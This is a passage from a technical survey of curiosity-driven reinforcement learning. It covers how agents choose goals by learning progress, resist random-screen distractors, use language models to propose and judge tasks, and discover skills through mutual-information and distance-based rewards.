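Next, a bandit like the one in CURIOUS picks a cluster, choosing uniformly at random 20 percent of the time and according to progress otherwise. The novelty rule then chooses an image from that cluster only. In the example above, if each room view has its own cluster and the screen's cluster shows no progress, the screen gets 0.2/4, or 5 percent, of the goals instead of 77 percent. The agent uses the same sampling to train its VAE, which should also stop the screen from taking up most of the code's capacity.

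### A television the agent can switch on

Kovač and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D environment with 14 objects in three rooms. The agent starts in front of a clock, in the same room as a television. It has seven actions, one of which turns the television on or off. When the agent turns it on, the screen shows one of 50,000 photographs at random, then has a 10 percent chance of switching to another at each step.

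The researchers tested the agents on 20 goal images that showed every object except the television. They compared the objects visible in the agent's final view with those in the goal image, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two have no object in common. The test is lenient because it ignores distance and viewing angle and counts an object even if only a pixel or two is visible. The table gives averages over 15 runs after 1,000 epochs of training, with ten goals per epoch.

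| Novelty rule | TV goals, rule alone | TV goals, with GRIMGEP | Score, rule alone | Score, with GRIMGEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based | 80% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.25 | 45% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.75 | 23% | 15% | 0.37 | 0.54 |

All three improvements in score are statistically significant. GRIMGEP also made the results more consistent. Without GRIMGEP, the spread between the count-based agent's runs (0.24) was larger than its average score (0.15), but with GRIMGEP the spread was about a quarter of the average score.

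In the two Skew-Fit rows, the stronger preference for rare images unexpectedly led to fewer television goals. In that condition, the agent chose too many television goals early on but later stopped doing so. One possible reason is that Skew-Fit measures rarity with a learned model, a VAE. As the VAE trains on more screen pictures, it may rate them as less unusual, whereas a counter treats each new picture as new.

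Without GRIMGEP, the agents' scores rose and then fell as they kept practising television goals, but this fall did not occur with GRIMGEP. Kovač and colleagues interpret it as catastrophic forgetting. Even a temporary fixation can lower an agent's final score. The Skew-Fit agent that eventually stopped focusing on television goals still ended with a lower score than its GRIMGEP counterpart.

It is less clear that learning progress kept the agent away from the screen. When the researchers kept the clusters but had the count-based agent choose among them uniformly, it still did not choose too many television goals. Clustering alone limits the screen's share of goals, because a cluster gets the same share whether it holds ten pictures or ten thousand. Without learning progress, however, the agent could not get away from its starting point. Many of the early clusters consisted mostly of images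 of the clock, so it kept choosing the clock and rarely practised objects in the other rooms.

An earlier experiment in a 2D world suggests that GRIMGEP also needs a preference for novelty. The agent could move between a starting room, a room with a movable object, and a room where closing its gripper turned on a randomly coloured screen. An agent with no preference for novelty mostly chose goals in the starting room. Adding GRIMGEP shifted this agent's goals to the room with the object, but its performance improved only modestly. Agents that combined GRIMGEP with a preference for novelty did better.

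### When the code mixes the controllable and the random

Much of GRIMGEP's success comes from its object detector, which already separates things that people have names for. Kovač and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the detector limits the method to realistic scenes, and in the 2D world they had to replace it with a second small VAE.

Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2018), in *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces*, simulated a seven-jointed arm and two balls. The arm could grasp one ball but could not control the other, which moved at random. Before acting, the agent learned a ten-number code from images of the balls in random positions. In one condition, the training objective favored a disentangled code, in which each number responds to only one feature of the scene. In the other, an ordinary VAE produced an entangled code, in which each number depended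 on both balls.

The agent then grouped the ten numbers into five pairs and treated each pair as a module, like the hand-made modules of the robot arm with cubes. It chose 10 percent of modules at random and the rest by learning progress. With the disentangled code, only the modules that encoded the graspable ball showed high learning progress. The agent had in effect discovered which features of the scene it could control, and it explored as well as an agent that received the true positions of the balls.

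With the entangled code, measured progress drifted randomly and no module stood out. Choosing modules by progress worked worse than ignoring progress and treating the whole code as one goal space. The selection rule was the same in both conditions, so its success depended on the code.

The code was also disentangled partly by luck. The agent learned it by watching, so nothing in the training concerned control. Laversanne-Finot and colleagues explain that because the balls differed in size, the network gained more from encoding the larger one first, and it encoded the smaller one later in separate numbers. It might not have separated two similar-looking balls as neatly.

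GRIMGEP could run into a similar problem if, for example, a photograph of a chair on the television landed in the same cluster as the real chair. Suppose a cluster contains 30 images of one room view and ten different screen pictures. Inverse-count weighting gives the view a total weight of 1 and the screen a total weight of 10, so 91 percent of the cluster's goals are screen pictures. The mixture can also create false progress. If the agent succeeds at 80 percent of the room goals and none of the screen goals, the cluster's average success falls from 0.40 to 0.07 when the screen's share of attempts rises from 50 to 91 percent. Absolute learning progress is then 0.33, so the agent would favour this cluster even though its skills haven't changed. Mixed regions misled Baranes and Oudeyer's simulated arm in the same way.

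### Distractors in recent work

The weakness of novelty rules hasn't gone away. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, criticise Skew-Fit and similar methods for committing to rare goals that may be unreachable. Their own rule multiplies novelty by an estimate of reachability:

SUN(g | s) = V(s, g) / n(g)

Here n(g) is the number of times the agent has visited goal g, and V(s, g) is between 0 and 1, and is higher the sooner and more reliably the agent can get from state s to g. An unreachable goal scores zero however novel it is. A particular photograph out of 50,000 would score almost zero because it appears so rarely.

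This gives the goal sampler the information that Skew-Fit's sampler lacks, without any clustering. But the agent has to learn V, and Yang and colleagues note that errors in V can still lead the agent to commit to unreachable goals. Their agent therefore drops a goal if V falls below what it was when the agent chose that goal. Random pictures may be especially hard to value correctly, because the training method treats states the agent happened to reach as if they had been its goals. A picture that appeared by chance then counts as a success, even though the agent can't repeat it. SUN outperformed the methods it was compared with in mazes and control tasks that included unreachable states and one-way moves, but these differ from a screen of random images.

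Televisions that respond to the agent's actions still defeat many exploration rewards. In the grid-world tests in *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026), adding such a television cut the successes of several well-known methods to almost none. The two methods that held up best reward disagreement among an ensemble of separately trained predictors. With enough data, the predictors converge on the same average forecast for a random picture, so the reward fades.

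The problem is considerably smaller when an agent's goals are chosen from outside. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, gave an agent a single fixed goal in a maze where one room contained random noise. An agent with a novelty bonus spent two to four times as long in that room as the single-goal agent did. The noise reduced success only slightly for both, by about 11 percent with the bonus and 8 percent without. In a related test, the agent's goal didn't exist anywhere in the maze. The agent explored the whole maze while looking for it, then wandered at random indefinitely. An impossible goal can therefore be useful for a while if pursuing it takes the agent to new places, which pressing the button on a television doesn't do.

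An agent that measures success in a learned code can be distracted by irrelevant parts of an image even when its goal is assigned. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) studies agents that receive a goal image and plan actions to bring the code of what they see closer to the code of that image. One recent system, LeWM, pushed a block into place in 96 percent of trials, but in only 1 percent when two coloured rectangles were added to the image as distractors. Byrd and colleagues split the code into a part that the agent's actions influence and a part that they don't, and plan with only the first. This raised success with the rectangles to 87 percent. On an arm-reaching task, it raised success with distractors from 7 to 48 percent but lowered success without them from 86 to 61 percent. The method assumes that no action can affect a distractor, so a television that the agent can switch on doesn't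 fit either part of the code.

Training an agent with more distractors doesn't reliably teach it to ignore them. In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) added up to eight moving objects that resembled the real target. With eight, existing systems kept an average of 42 percent of their normal success rate, even though they had trained with the same number of distractors. A system that also received a written description of the task kept 84 percent. The description helps because the same object can be the target in one task and a distractor in another. An agent that chooses its own goals would have to write that description itself.

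Some recent agents that choose their own goals avoid the problem by not using images as goals. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) defines goals by hand in a grid world, for example as the number of objects of each kind, and computes them from the simulator's full state. Random pictures can't become goals there unless the designer includes them in the definition.

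## Goals written in language, chosen by predicted progress or judged interest

A goal can also be a sentence, such as "grow a carrot". Sentences keep random pictures out of the goal space and can describe almost anything, but there are too many of them for an agent to measure its progress on each. If an agent spreads 500,000 episodes evenly over 25,000 goals, it gets 20 attempts at each, or 10 in each half of the record. On records that short, a goal decided by a coin toss shows nearly as much absolute progress as a real skill, and the agent has already used all its training episodes. Separate tests would take even more episodes, since testing every goal just once per 1,000 practice episodes means running 25 test episodes for each practice episode.

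Pooling attempts across similar goals reduces the number of attempts each goal needs, as it did for the robot arm's modules, but someone has to decide which sentences describe similar goals.

### Predicting success from the sentence

*MAGELLAN*, by Gaven, Carta and colleagues, lets the agent learn which goals are alike. The agent is a language model with 248 million parameters that receives a description of its situation, chooses actions, and learns by reinforcement. A second copy of the model takes the goal and the starting scene as input, and a small network on top of it outputs C(g), the estimated probability that the agent will reach goal g. This predictor trains on the outcomes of the agent's last 5,000 attempts, so C(g) rises and falls with the agent's recent success at g.

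The system also stores earlier versions of the predictor's weights. Its estimate of absolute learning progress compares the current version with an old one on the same goal:

ALP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

Suppose the agent has learned to grow carrots but has never tried to grow tomatoes. Training on the carrot results also raises the prediction for tomatoes if the model represents the two goal sentences similarly. If the old predictor gives tomatoes 0.2 and the current one gives 0.6, the estimated progress is 0.4, even though the agent hasn't tried that goal yet. The agent draws some goals at random, a share that falls from 100 to 20 percent during training, and draws the rest in proportion to these estimates.

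### A zoo where most goals are impossible

The test environment was Little-Zoo, a text world in which a goal combines an instruction with the objects in the scene. The agent grows a plant by watering a seed, a herbivore by feeding it a grown plant, and a carnivore by feeding it a grown herbivore. The shortest solutions range from 2 actions for grasping an object to 10 for growing a carnivore.

Some goals are impossible for reasons that aren't obvious. "Grow coyote" can't be achieved in a scene with water, a baby coyote, a baby cow and a baby elephant, because there is no plant to feed the cow or the elephant.

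The full goal space has 19,531,250 goals, of which 92 percent are impossible. For the main experiment, the researchers sampled 25,000 goals and lowered the impossible share to 80 percent, because random exploration otherwise took too long to find anything learnable. Grasping goals made up 16 percent of the sample, plant goals 3.2 percent, herbivore goals 0.7 percent and carnivore goals 0.1 percent.

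The researchers compared MAGELLAN with uniform sampling and with two other ways of measuring progress. One kept a separate success record for each goal, and the other kept one for each of five hand-defined groups of goals. One group contained all the impossible goals, so the agent using these groups never had to work out which goals were impossible.

Over eight runs of 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without hand-made groups that reached 90 percent success in all four categories. Agents with separate records never mastered carnivores. Agents using the hand-made groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, which the researchers attribute to exploration. Choosing randomly among five groups selects carnivores one time in five, while choosing randomly among individual goals selects them about one time in a thousand. MAGELLAN can extend predicted progress from one goal to similar ones,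 but the agent still has to achieve the first success by chance.

The similarities between goals that the language model captured before this training weren't enough. When the researchers froze the model and trained only the small network on top, the agent got no further than growing plants. With full training, the predictor grouped impossible goals partly by the missing ingredient, such as water, so it had learned something about the rules of the zoo as well as the wording of the goals.

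The predictor also worked fairly well on goals outside the training set. Its average error in predicted success was 0.11, compared with 0.09 for hand-made groups and 0.53 for separate records, which start every new goal at zero. It did worst on carnivores, where it overestimated the agent's success, with an error of 0.30.

### Replacing all the goals during training

The researchers then stopped one training run at ten points and replaced every goal with an unseen one from the same categories. They continued training from each point for 50,000 episodes with each selection method.

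The result depended on what the agent was learning when its goals were replaced. At the first replacement, no goal showed any progress, so MAGELLAN had nothing to generalise, and the hand-made groups found new learnable goals sooner. When the agent was partway through learning carnivores, MAGELLAN switched immediately to the new carnivore goals and matched the hand-made groups. When the goals were replaced late in training, success fell under uniform sampling and separate records and did not recover within the 50,000 episodes, but it stayed high under MAGELLAN and the hand-made groups.

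This is good evidence that predicted progress still works when the goals change, but only for new goals of familiar kinds. Little-Zoo is also deterministic, so the experiments included impossible goals but none that depended on chance, such as a coin toss. In principle, the predictor should handle a coin toss well, since its old and current versions should both settle near 0.5.

A wrong prediction can lead an agent to neglect a goal it could learn. In one run, the predictor grouped a few carnivore goals with the impossible ones. If the past and current estimates of success on such a goal are both zero, the estimated progress is also zero, and the agent practises the goal only when it picks it at random.

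*HERAKLES* (2025) reused MAGELLAN to choose goals for a language-model agent. That agent can complete several goals in one episode, so the sampler re-estimates progress from the current state each time the agent needs a new goal.

### Learnable but pointless

Even a perfect measure of progress might not lead to useful practice. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that a rich world contains endless goals that an agent can learn but that aren't worth learning. Their example is an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly different ways. Its success rate on each arrangement rises with practice, and there is always another arrangement to learn.

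This is probably the strongest objection to choosing goals by learning progress, because the progress is real and better measurement would not remove it. The agent does learn something from the silverware, unlike from a coin toss. A designer needs some standard of what is worth learning to call this a waste of time, and a success rate doesn't provide one.

Zhang and colleagues take that standard from a language model, which has read a great deal of what people write about interesting and boring things. Their system, OMNI, first computes absolute learning progress for each task. The language model then sees which tasks the agent already does well and labels the others as interesting or boring. The sampling weight of a task is

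w = LP × m, where m = 1 for interesting tasks and 0.001 for boring ones.

If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all show the same progress, choosing tasks by progress alone would give the interesting ones 14 percent of the practice. Adding the judge raises their share to more than 99 percent.

The system works through the tasks from easiest to hardest. It marks the task with the highest success rate as interesting, prompts the model to identify which remaining tasks are boring in comparison, and sets those aside before taking the next one. For example, once "collect wood" is marked interesting, the model labels "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood" as boring, and the next task might be "place table".

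### A game padded with boring and impossible tasks

The main experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 tasks as interesting, then added 90 numerical repeats of them and 1,023 tasks that always counted as failures. Two further conditions added compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", or synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". They also hand-coded a judge with the correct labels built in.

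The table shows how many tasks the agents learned to perform at least 20 percent of the time, with the number of interesting ones in brackets. The figures are medians over ten runs, which lasted 100 million steps in the first condition and 30 million in the others.

| Boring tasks | Uniform | Progress alone | Progress and language model | Progress and hand-written judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 repeats | 4 (3) | 55 (9) | 82 (14) | similar to language model |
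| 195 repeats and compounds | 6 (3) | 67 (9) | 96 (11) | 101 (11) |
| 540 repeats and synonyms | 80 (20) | 302 (53) | 307 (66) | 389 (66) |

In the last condition, 90 tasks counted as interesting because the synonyms of the original 15 did too.

Progress alone was enough to deal with the impossible tasks, since the agent never makes any on them. The judge helped with the boring ones. In the first condition, it also raised the number of boring tasks the agent learned from about 46 to 68, although the agent hardly practised them. An agent that can reach iron presumably needs little extra practice to collect two pieces. The judge's benefit therefore came partly from steering practice towards skills that help with other tasks.

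The ordering was similar in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 instruction sequences. The agent learned 8 tasks with the judge, 4 with progress alone and 1 with uniform sampling. Average success stayed below 1 percent for all three, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would do on a task set that the agent could mostly master.

The first Crafter condition is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because all three worked examples in the prompt labelled repeats of a mastered task as boring, and the language model could copy the pattern. The compound tasks are a better test. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler judge that grouped task descriptions by similarity of wording. It matched the language model on repeats but did significantly worse once they added compounds. Judged by wording, "collect wood and stone" is a new task, but an agent that can already collect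 each has little left to learn from it.

### The judge's errors and the judge's taste

The language model misjudged the synonyms. Once the agent could "collect wood", the model rated "gather wood" as boring. That would be right for someone who knows English, but the agent didn't and had to learn each wording separately. It learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 it learned with progress alone. After the researchers described this limitation to the model, the total rose to 393. They had noticed the problem by comparing the model's judgments with those of their hand-written judge, but nobody can write a complete judge for an open-ended world.

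Choosing tasks by human interest might be a mistake even with an accurate judge, because a task that people find dull gets a thousandth of its normal weight even if it would be useful later. Craftax experiments by Pappalardo and colleagues give an example, although they didn't test OMNI. One agent had to learn to hold 64 pieces of wood. Practising with smaller amounts helps, but OMNI's judge is meant to reject such numerical repeats.

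Their language model judges how useful a task is for other tasks, not how interesting it is. In simplified form, the system's main score is

S(g) = LP(g) × [w(g) + α · D(g)]

where w(g) is the importance of task g itself, D(g) is the value of the unsolved tasks it should help with, and α sets the balance between them. With this score and a separate estimate of which tasks the agent was ready for, the agent succeeded at the 64-wood task in 17 percent of attempts, averaged over five runs. It succeeded in 79 percent of attempts at placing a furnace. An agent that counted only progress on the target itself scored zero on both. That comparison is harsh, because until the second agent made some progress on the target, it had no reason to prefer any of the other tasks. Still, whether collecting more wood is pointless clearly depends on what the agent is trying to learn.

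Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, argue that agents learning in isolation can't be expected to discover the goals that people care about, since people get most of their own goals from others. This is a fair reason to give agents human taste in goals if the aim is a useful household robot, but a weaker one if the aim is to discover skills that nobody has thought of. A language model may not reproduce human taste accurately, though, as the title of *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) indicates.

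Zhang and colleagues expect any judge to fail eventually if a system optimises against it. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. If they trained a task generator to produce tasks the judge rated as interesting, it might learn to exploit the judge's errors. The same risk arises when a language model scores theorems it has written itself. They propose correcting the judge with new human feedback as often as necessary. Their experiments didn't train anything to maximise the judge's ratings, so they don't show how soon a judge would fail.

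*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) tries to define interest without relying on human taste. It treats something as interesting if it is likely to help a system compress its data further, and argues that past compression progress can statistically predict future progress. This definition is close to learning progress but emphasizes future gains.

### Letting the model write the tasks

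Zhang and colleagues also tried OMNI without a fixed task list, in a simulated kitchen. GPT-4 proposed tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks, while an agent trained on tasks chosen by learning progress alone learned 2, and one trained on uniformly sampled tasks learned none. Most of this gap probably comes from the difficulty of the tasks rather than from how interesting they were. The two comparison agents received randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard, whereas GPT-4 had information about what the agent could already do.

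In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) went further and had a language model write the whole environment as code, including the objects, the reward and a separate test for success. The system keeps an archive of solved and failed tasks and shows the model some of them when it asks for a new one. It then compares the proposal with the most similar archived tasks and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. Otherwise, a simulated robot trains on it. In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the system discarded one proposal.

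When the researchers removed both the request for interesting tasks and the second check, the system produced a significantly narrower range of tasks, measured by the spread of the task descriptions and code. This comparison used three runs in which they assumed that the robot would solve every task. They also trained robots in five runs per condition and counted the tasks that were new, solved and interesting. The full system also scored higher on this count, but a language model decided which tasks were interesting, so the measure favours a system built to satisfy such a model.

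*Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that recent systems of this type still filter their tasks with an explicit notion of interest, a reward or a program that checks results. Writing tasks as code gives these systems many more possible goals, but they still need a rule for choosing among them.

### When the model also decides whether the agent succeeded

An open-ended goal space also needs an open-ended achievement function. In OMNI-EPIC, a language model writes programs that test whether the agent succeeded. These tests agreed with human evaluators 72.7 percent of the time in a study with 50 participants. Faldor and colleagues had considered having a model judge success from images of the robot instead, but found the models of the time too inaccurate.

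Colas and colleagues built LMA3, an agent that acts in a text-based kitchen and uses a language model, a 2023 version of ChatGPT, to describe what it has achieved, propose new goals made of two to four familiar steps, and decide whether it has reached them. In 10,000 episodes, the agent collected about 9,000 differently worded goals. But nearly all the more complex goals that the model proposed were recipes, which the researchers attribute to the narrow environment. Changing 11 examples in a prompt also shifted the agent's goals, with more abstract examples leading to more varied and more abstract goals.

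To test the model as a judge, the researchers labelled 100 of the agent's attempts by hand, 56 as successes and 44 as failures. The model misclassified 9 percent of the failures as successes and 9 percent of the successes as failures. A current model would probably do better, but even a low rate of false positives matters a great deal when success is rare. In this sample, about 7 percent of the attempts the model classified as successes were failures. If the agent succeeded only 5 percent of the time, the same error rates would raise that share to about two thirds.

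False positives also weaken the selection rules that depend on success rates. With a 9 percent error rate, an impossible goal appears to have p = 0.09. The 1−p rule would then score it 0.91, near the top of the list, because the goal looks hard but achievable. With 10 attempts in each half of the record, random errors alone would also raise the goal's absolute learning progress from zero to an average of about 0.09.

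LMA3 can also preserve a wrong judgment, though it doesn't select goals by progress. For each goal, it stores the sequence of actions that the language model judged successful and replaces it only with a shorter one. If the model wrongly accepts an attempt that stopped too early, those actions can replace a longer sequence that worked, and the agent will then repeat the failure whenever it pursues that goal.

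## Skills that differ only enough to be told apart

The language model in LMA3 sometimes misjudged whether the agent had reached a goal. An agent can also waste its practice when the judge is almost always right, nothing in the world is random and every goal is within reach. This happens in unsupervised skill discovery, where the agent receives no goal descriptions, only a label, such as a number from 1 to 8, and has to develop a behaviour, called a skill, to go with it.

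### A reward for being recognisable

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, the system that most later work extends or criticises. At the start of each episode, DIAYN draws a label at random and feeds it to the policy as an extra input. A classifier takes each state the agent visits and estimates the probability of every label. The agent gets a higher reward when the classifier gives the true label a high probability. As the two train together, the classifier gets better at recognising skills and the agent learns behaviour that is easier to recognise.

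Here the label is the agent's goal, and the classifier is the achievement function. Labels are sampled uniformly, so any trap has to come from what the labels end up meaning.

The reward comes from the mutual information between the state S and the label Z, the same kind of quantity that Skew-Fit started from:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

Writing these two uncertainties about the label, before and after seeing the state, as averages gives

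I(S; Z) = E[log p(z | s) − log p(z)]

The true probability p(z | s) is too expensive to calculate, so DIAYN uses the classifier's estimate q(z | s) instead. On average, no estimate can score better than the true probability, so this substitution gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The agent's reward at each step is the term inside the average:

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

### Eight poses, three bits

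With eight equally likely labels, p(z) is 1/8. A classifier that guesses uniformly assigns the true label a probability of 1/8, so the reward is zero. If it assigns the true label 1/2, the reward is 2 bits. If it assigns 1, the reward is log₂ 8, or 3 bits (2.08 in the natural logarithms that Eysenbach and colleagues use). The average reward across eight skills can't exceed this, because the mutual information can't exceed H(Z).

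Suppose a four-legged robot adopts eight poses that differ by two degrees in one knee. The simulator reports the angle exactly, so the classifier can learn to read the label from it, and the robot earns 3 bits. Running in eight different directions would also earn 3 bits, because the formula doesn't measure how different the skills are.

Running may even get a lower reward than posing. Suppose the reward is zero until a skill becomes recognisable, which takes 5 steps of a 200-step episode for the poses and 40 for the running directions. The poses then average 2.9 bits per step and the runs 2.4. The poses are a degenerate set of goals because they satisfy the formula but the robot learns almost nothing from them.

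Eysenbach and colleagues knew that a slight difference in states is enough to tell two skills apart, so they also rewarded each skill for acting as randomly as possible. A robot with shaky joints can't reliably hold its knee within two degrees of a given angle, so its skills have to differ by more than that to be recognisable. But this effect weakens once the differences between skills are larger than the shaking.

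They also kept the label probabilities fixed. An earlier method, VIC, learned them and drew the more diverse skills more often, so the other skills got no training. On a simulated runner, VIC soon used only a handful of skills. This kind of diversity collapse also affects systems that write their own problems.

### What the skills looked like

DIAYN found some impressive skills without any task reward. A simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, learned to run forwards and backwards and to flip, and a four-legged robot, the ant, learned to jump and to walk in curves. In a simple world where the state was only a position, six skills spread out from the centre, because they could be told apart only by where they went. The ant's state has 111 numbers, and a difference in any of them could be enough to identify the skill.

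Later tests of DIAYN were less favourable. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained it on the ant with continuous labels and got only static poses. They also measured the distance between each robot's first and final states, after scaling the coordinates to comparable units. For both the ant and the half-cheetah, DIAYN and a related method, DADS, produced less change than random actions did. They explain that a classifier can recover the label more accurately from predictable, static behaviour.

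More training could make the skills less useful. A second controller that chose among the half-cheetah's learned skills to get it over hurdles did worse with DIAYN and DADS skills trained for 2 million episodes than with those trained for 500,000. Eysenbach and colleagues had reported success on a hurdle task, so training length may explain part of the disagreement.

### Rewarding distance

Park and colleagues' remedy, LSD, rewards the agent for travelling far through the state space in a direction set by the label. The system learns a code φ(s) with as many numbers as the label has, and maximises

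E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z], where ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

Here s₀ and s_T are the first and last states of an episode. The constraint prevents the code from exaggerating small differences, since two states can't be further apart in the code than they really are. For a label of length 1, a pose 0.03 units from the starting state earns at most 0.03, while a run that ends 30 units away can earn 30, since the reward is no longer capped at log 8.

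LSD shifts the skill labels so that they average to zero, which makes the average reward zero for any behaviour that all the skills share. Without the shift, eight labels would be lists with a single 1 and seven 0s, and eight identical skills could still earn a reward. For example, if the code records distance in its first number, a run of 100 units earns 100 under the first label and nothing under the others, an average of 12.5.

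With 16 such labels, the ant learned five ways of moving around, six rotations, three poses and two flips. With continuous labels, LSD covered more ground on the ant and a humanoid than six earlier methods, even when some of those had help in focusing on position. In a toy world, Park and colleagues trained a point that could move one unit per step along each axis, in episodes of ten steps, then tested it on goals up to 80 units away along each axis. Without further training, LSD reached 92 percent of the goals, compared with 15 percent for the better of two DIAYN versions. An LSD label stands for a direction the agent can keep following, whereas a DIAYN label tends to stand for a place the agent has visited.

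Some redundancy returned when the continuous labels had three to five numbers. The ant still mainly moved across the flat floor, so it went in the same direction for several labels.

### Rewarding what is hard to change

LSD treats all coordinates alike, so it favours the ones that are easiest to change. If a robot arm can move its gripper 0.5 units, carrying a cube along would raise the total distance from 0.5 to about 0.71, so the arm gets most of the reward without touching the cube. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found that in three simulated tasks with an arm and an object, LSD, DIAYN and DADS all varied the arm's movements and ignored the object. LSD's earlier success with such objects had depended on the designers showing it only the object's part of the state.

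Their method, CSD, keeps LSD's reward but replaces ordinary distance with a measure of how unlikely a change is under the agent's current behaviour. A model predicts the next state and how much it usually varies. For one coordinate, the distance is the squared gap between the actual and predicted values, divided by the predicted variance.

Suppose the model predicts no movement on average, with a typical deviation of 0.1 for the gripper and 0.01 for the cube. A shift of 0.1 then counts as 1 for the gripper and 100 for the cube. Once the agent regularly pushes the cube that far, the cube's typical deviation rises to 0.1 and the same push counts as only 1, which gives the agent a reason to move on to something harder.

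In a simulated kitchen, the reward for moving a sliding cabinet door was high at first and fell once the agent could do it, and the agent went on to lift the kettle and open the microwave. With 16 skills, CSD completed an average of 10 of the kitchen's 13 tasks, compared with 4 for DIAYN, 2 for LSD and 0 for DADS. A task counted if the agent completed it in any of 50 attempts, which is lenient, but the same rule applied to every method.

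Park and colleagues expect CSD to instead miss skills that involve little change, such as slow movements, because it still rewards large variations in state. They also didn't test it on camera images, where a small change in the scene can alter many pixels.

### Counting time steps

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) measures the distance between two states by the minimum number of time steps needed to get from one to the other. Two images can look almost the same and still be many steps apart. METRA uses the same reward as LSD but requires the codes of states one step apart to differ by at most 1. For a label of length 1, a pose that takes 5 steps to reach can therefore earn at most 5, while a 200-step run can earn up to 200.

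The METRA paper compared its method with 11 earlier ones in five environments. The ant and half-cheetah received numerical states, while the four-legged robot, humanoid and kitchen arm received camera images. Only METRA learned from camera images to move the four-legged robot and the humanoid in different directions. This result depended on a coloured floor that let the robots infer their position.

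Counting steps also favours some skills over others. The code measures the distance between two states by the number of steps in the shorter direction, so if knocking a cup off a table takes one step, the two states are one step apart, even if the robot could never put the cup back. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) points out that METRA's skills also move through the state space as fast as possible, which a designer might not want. The paper's alternative reward penalises the difference between the label and the movement in the code, so the label can also set the speed.

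Mutual information may not have caused the problem. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) show that METRA learns its code by approximately maximising a lower bound on mutual information, and that its reward amounts to another such bound plus a term that encourages exploration. A simpler method they built on this analysis performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks. This suggests that designers can fix the problem by adding to mutual information instead of abandoning it, although DIAYN's original reward is still inadequate because the exploration term matters for performance. They also found that METRA's training procedure limits only the average squared step in the code, so distances in the code needn't match time steps exactly.

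### Different but useless

Recent papers still describe static and redundant skills as a weakness of mutual-information methods. *SCALAR* (2026) repeats that the reward can saturate once a classifier separates the skills perfectly, and *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) mentions redundant skills and skills confined to a small area. Both papers summarise older experiments. The newer evidence comes from experiments on agents with more complicated bodies, where methods that reward distance also fail.

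Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, trained METRA on a simulated humanoid with 69 action dimensions. The humanoid's arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and at random. The skills it learned may differ a great deal, but it is hard to think of a task that needs them. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) likewise reports that METRA failed on a complex humanoid unless it had example data or a restricted set of variables to explore.

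Rho and colleagues' solution starts with 20 recorded human motions. Before the robot acts, the system learns a code that gives each motion its own direction. The robot then practises imitating the motions and exploring the directions between them. It learned to walk, run, sidestep and punch, and found variations on these movements.

This system uses DIAYN's reward, but the code already had a meaning before the robot started earning rewards from it. In DIAYN, training the classifier and the agent together determines what counts as a difference, and both do well even if that difference is trivial. Giving the code a meaning in advance prevents this, but a person has to choose the motions.

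Designers often make a similar choice by hand. Eysenbach and colleagues suggested showing the classifier only the robot's position when the aim is to move around. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025), a robot learned to crawl only after researchers specified body height as something to vary. Such hints keep the robot away from useless differences, but they also limit what it can discover.

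### Changes that don't depend on the label

In principle, none of these objectives rewards random events. A screen showing random pictures adds no mutual information, as with Skew-Fit's starting objective. It also adds nothing on average to the distance-based rewards, because random changes in the code are as likely to go against the label's direction as along it. A clock that moves steadily also adds no reward on average if the labels average to zero, since it moves the same way under every label.

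The same property hides side effects. DUSDi, a method for learning to control one variable at a time, gives a reward when the chosen variable carries information about the skill's label and a penalty when other variables do. If every skill knocks over the same vase, the vase's state carries no information about the label, so the penalty is zero. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) reports that DUSDi's penalty doesn't always produce focused skills, because it doesn't explicitly reduce side effects.

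Noise can also disrupt learning even when it earns no reward. In the crawling experiments, heavy noise in the robot's observations made skill discovery unstable by hiding the differences that the reward depended on. The researchers had to start with little noise and add more later. *Periodic Skill Discovery* (2025), which learns repeating movements such as gaits, warns that its method may do poorly under large, persistent disturbances, such as constant interference from another agent.

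*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) measured how irrelevant coordinates, or distractors, affect agents that have an ordinary task reward, so its figures are only suggestive for skill discovery. A walking robot with 24 real state dimensions could handle 50 distractors but did much worse with 100. An arm with 6 real dimensions failed with 50. According to a curve fitted to the results, once distractors outnumbered real dimensions, doubling the ratio of distractors to real dimensions cut the return by about 70 percent.

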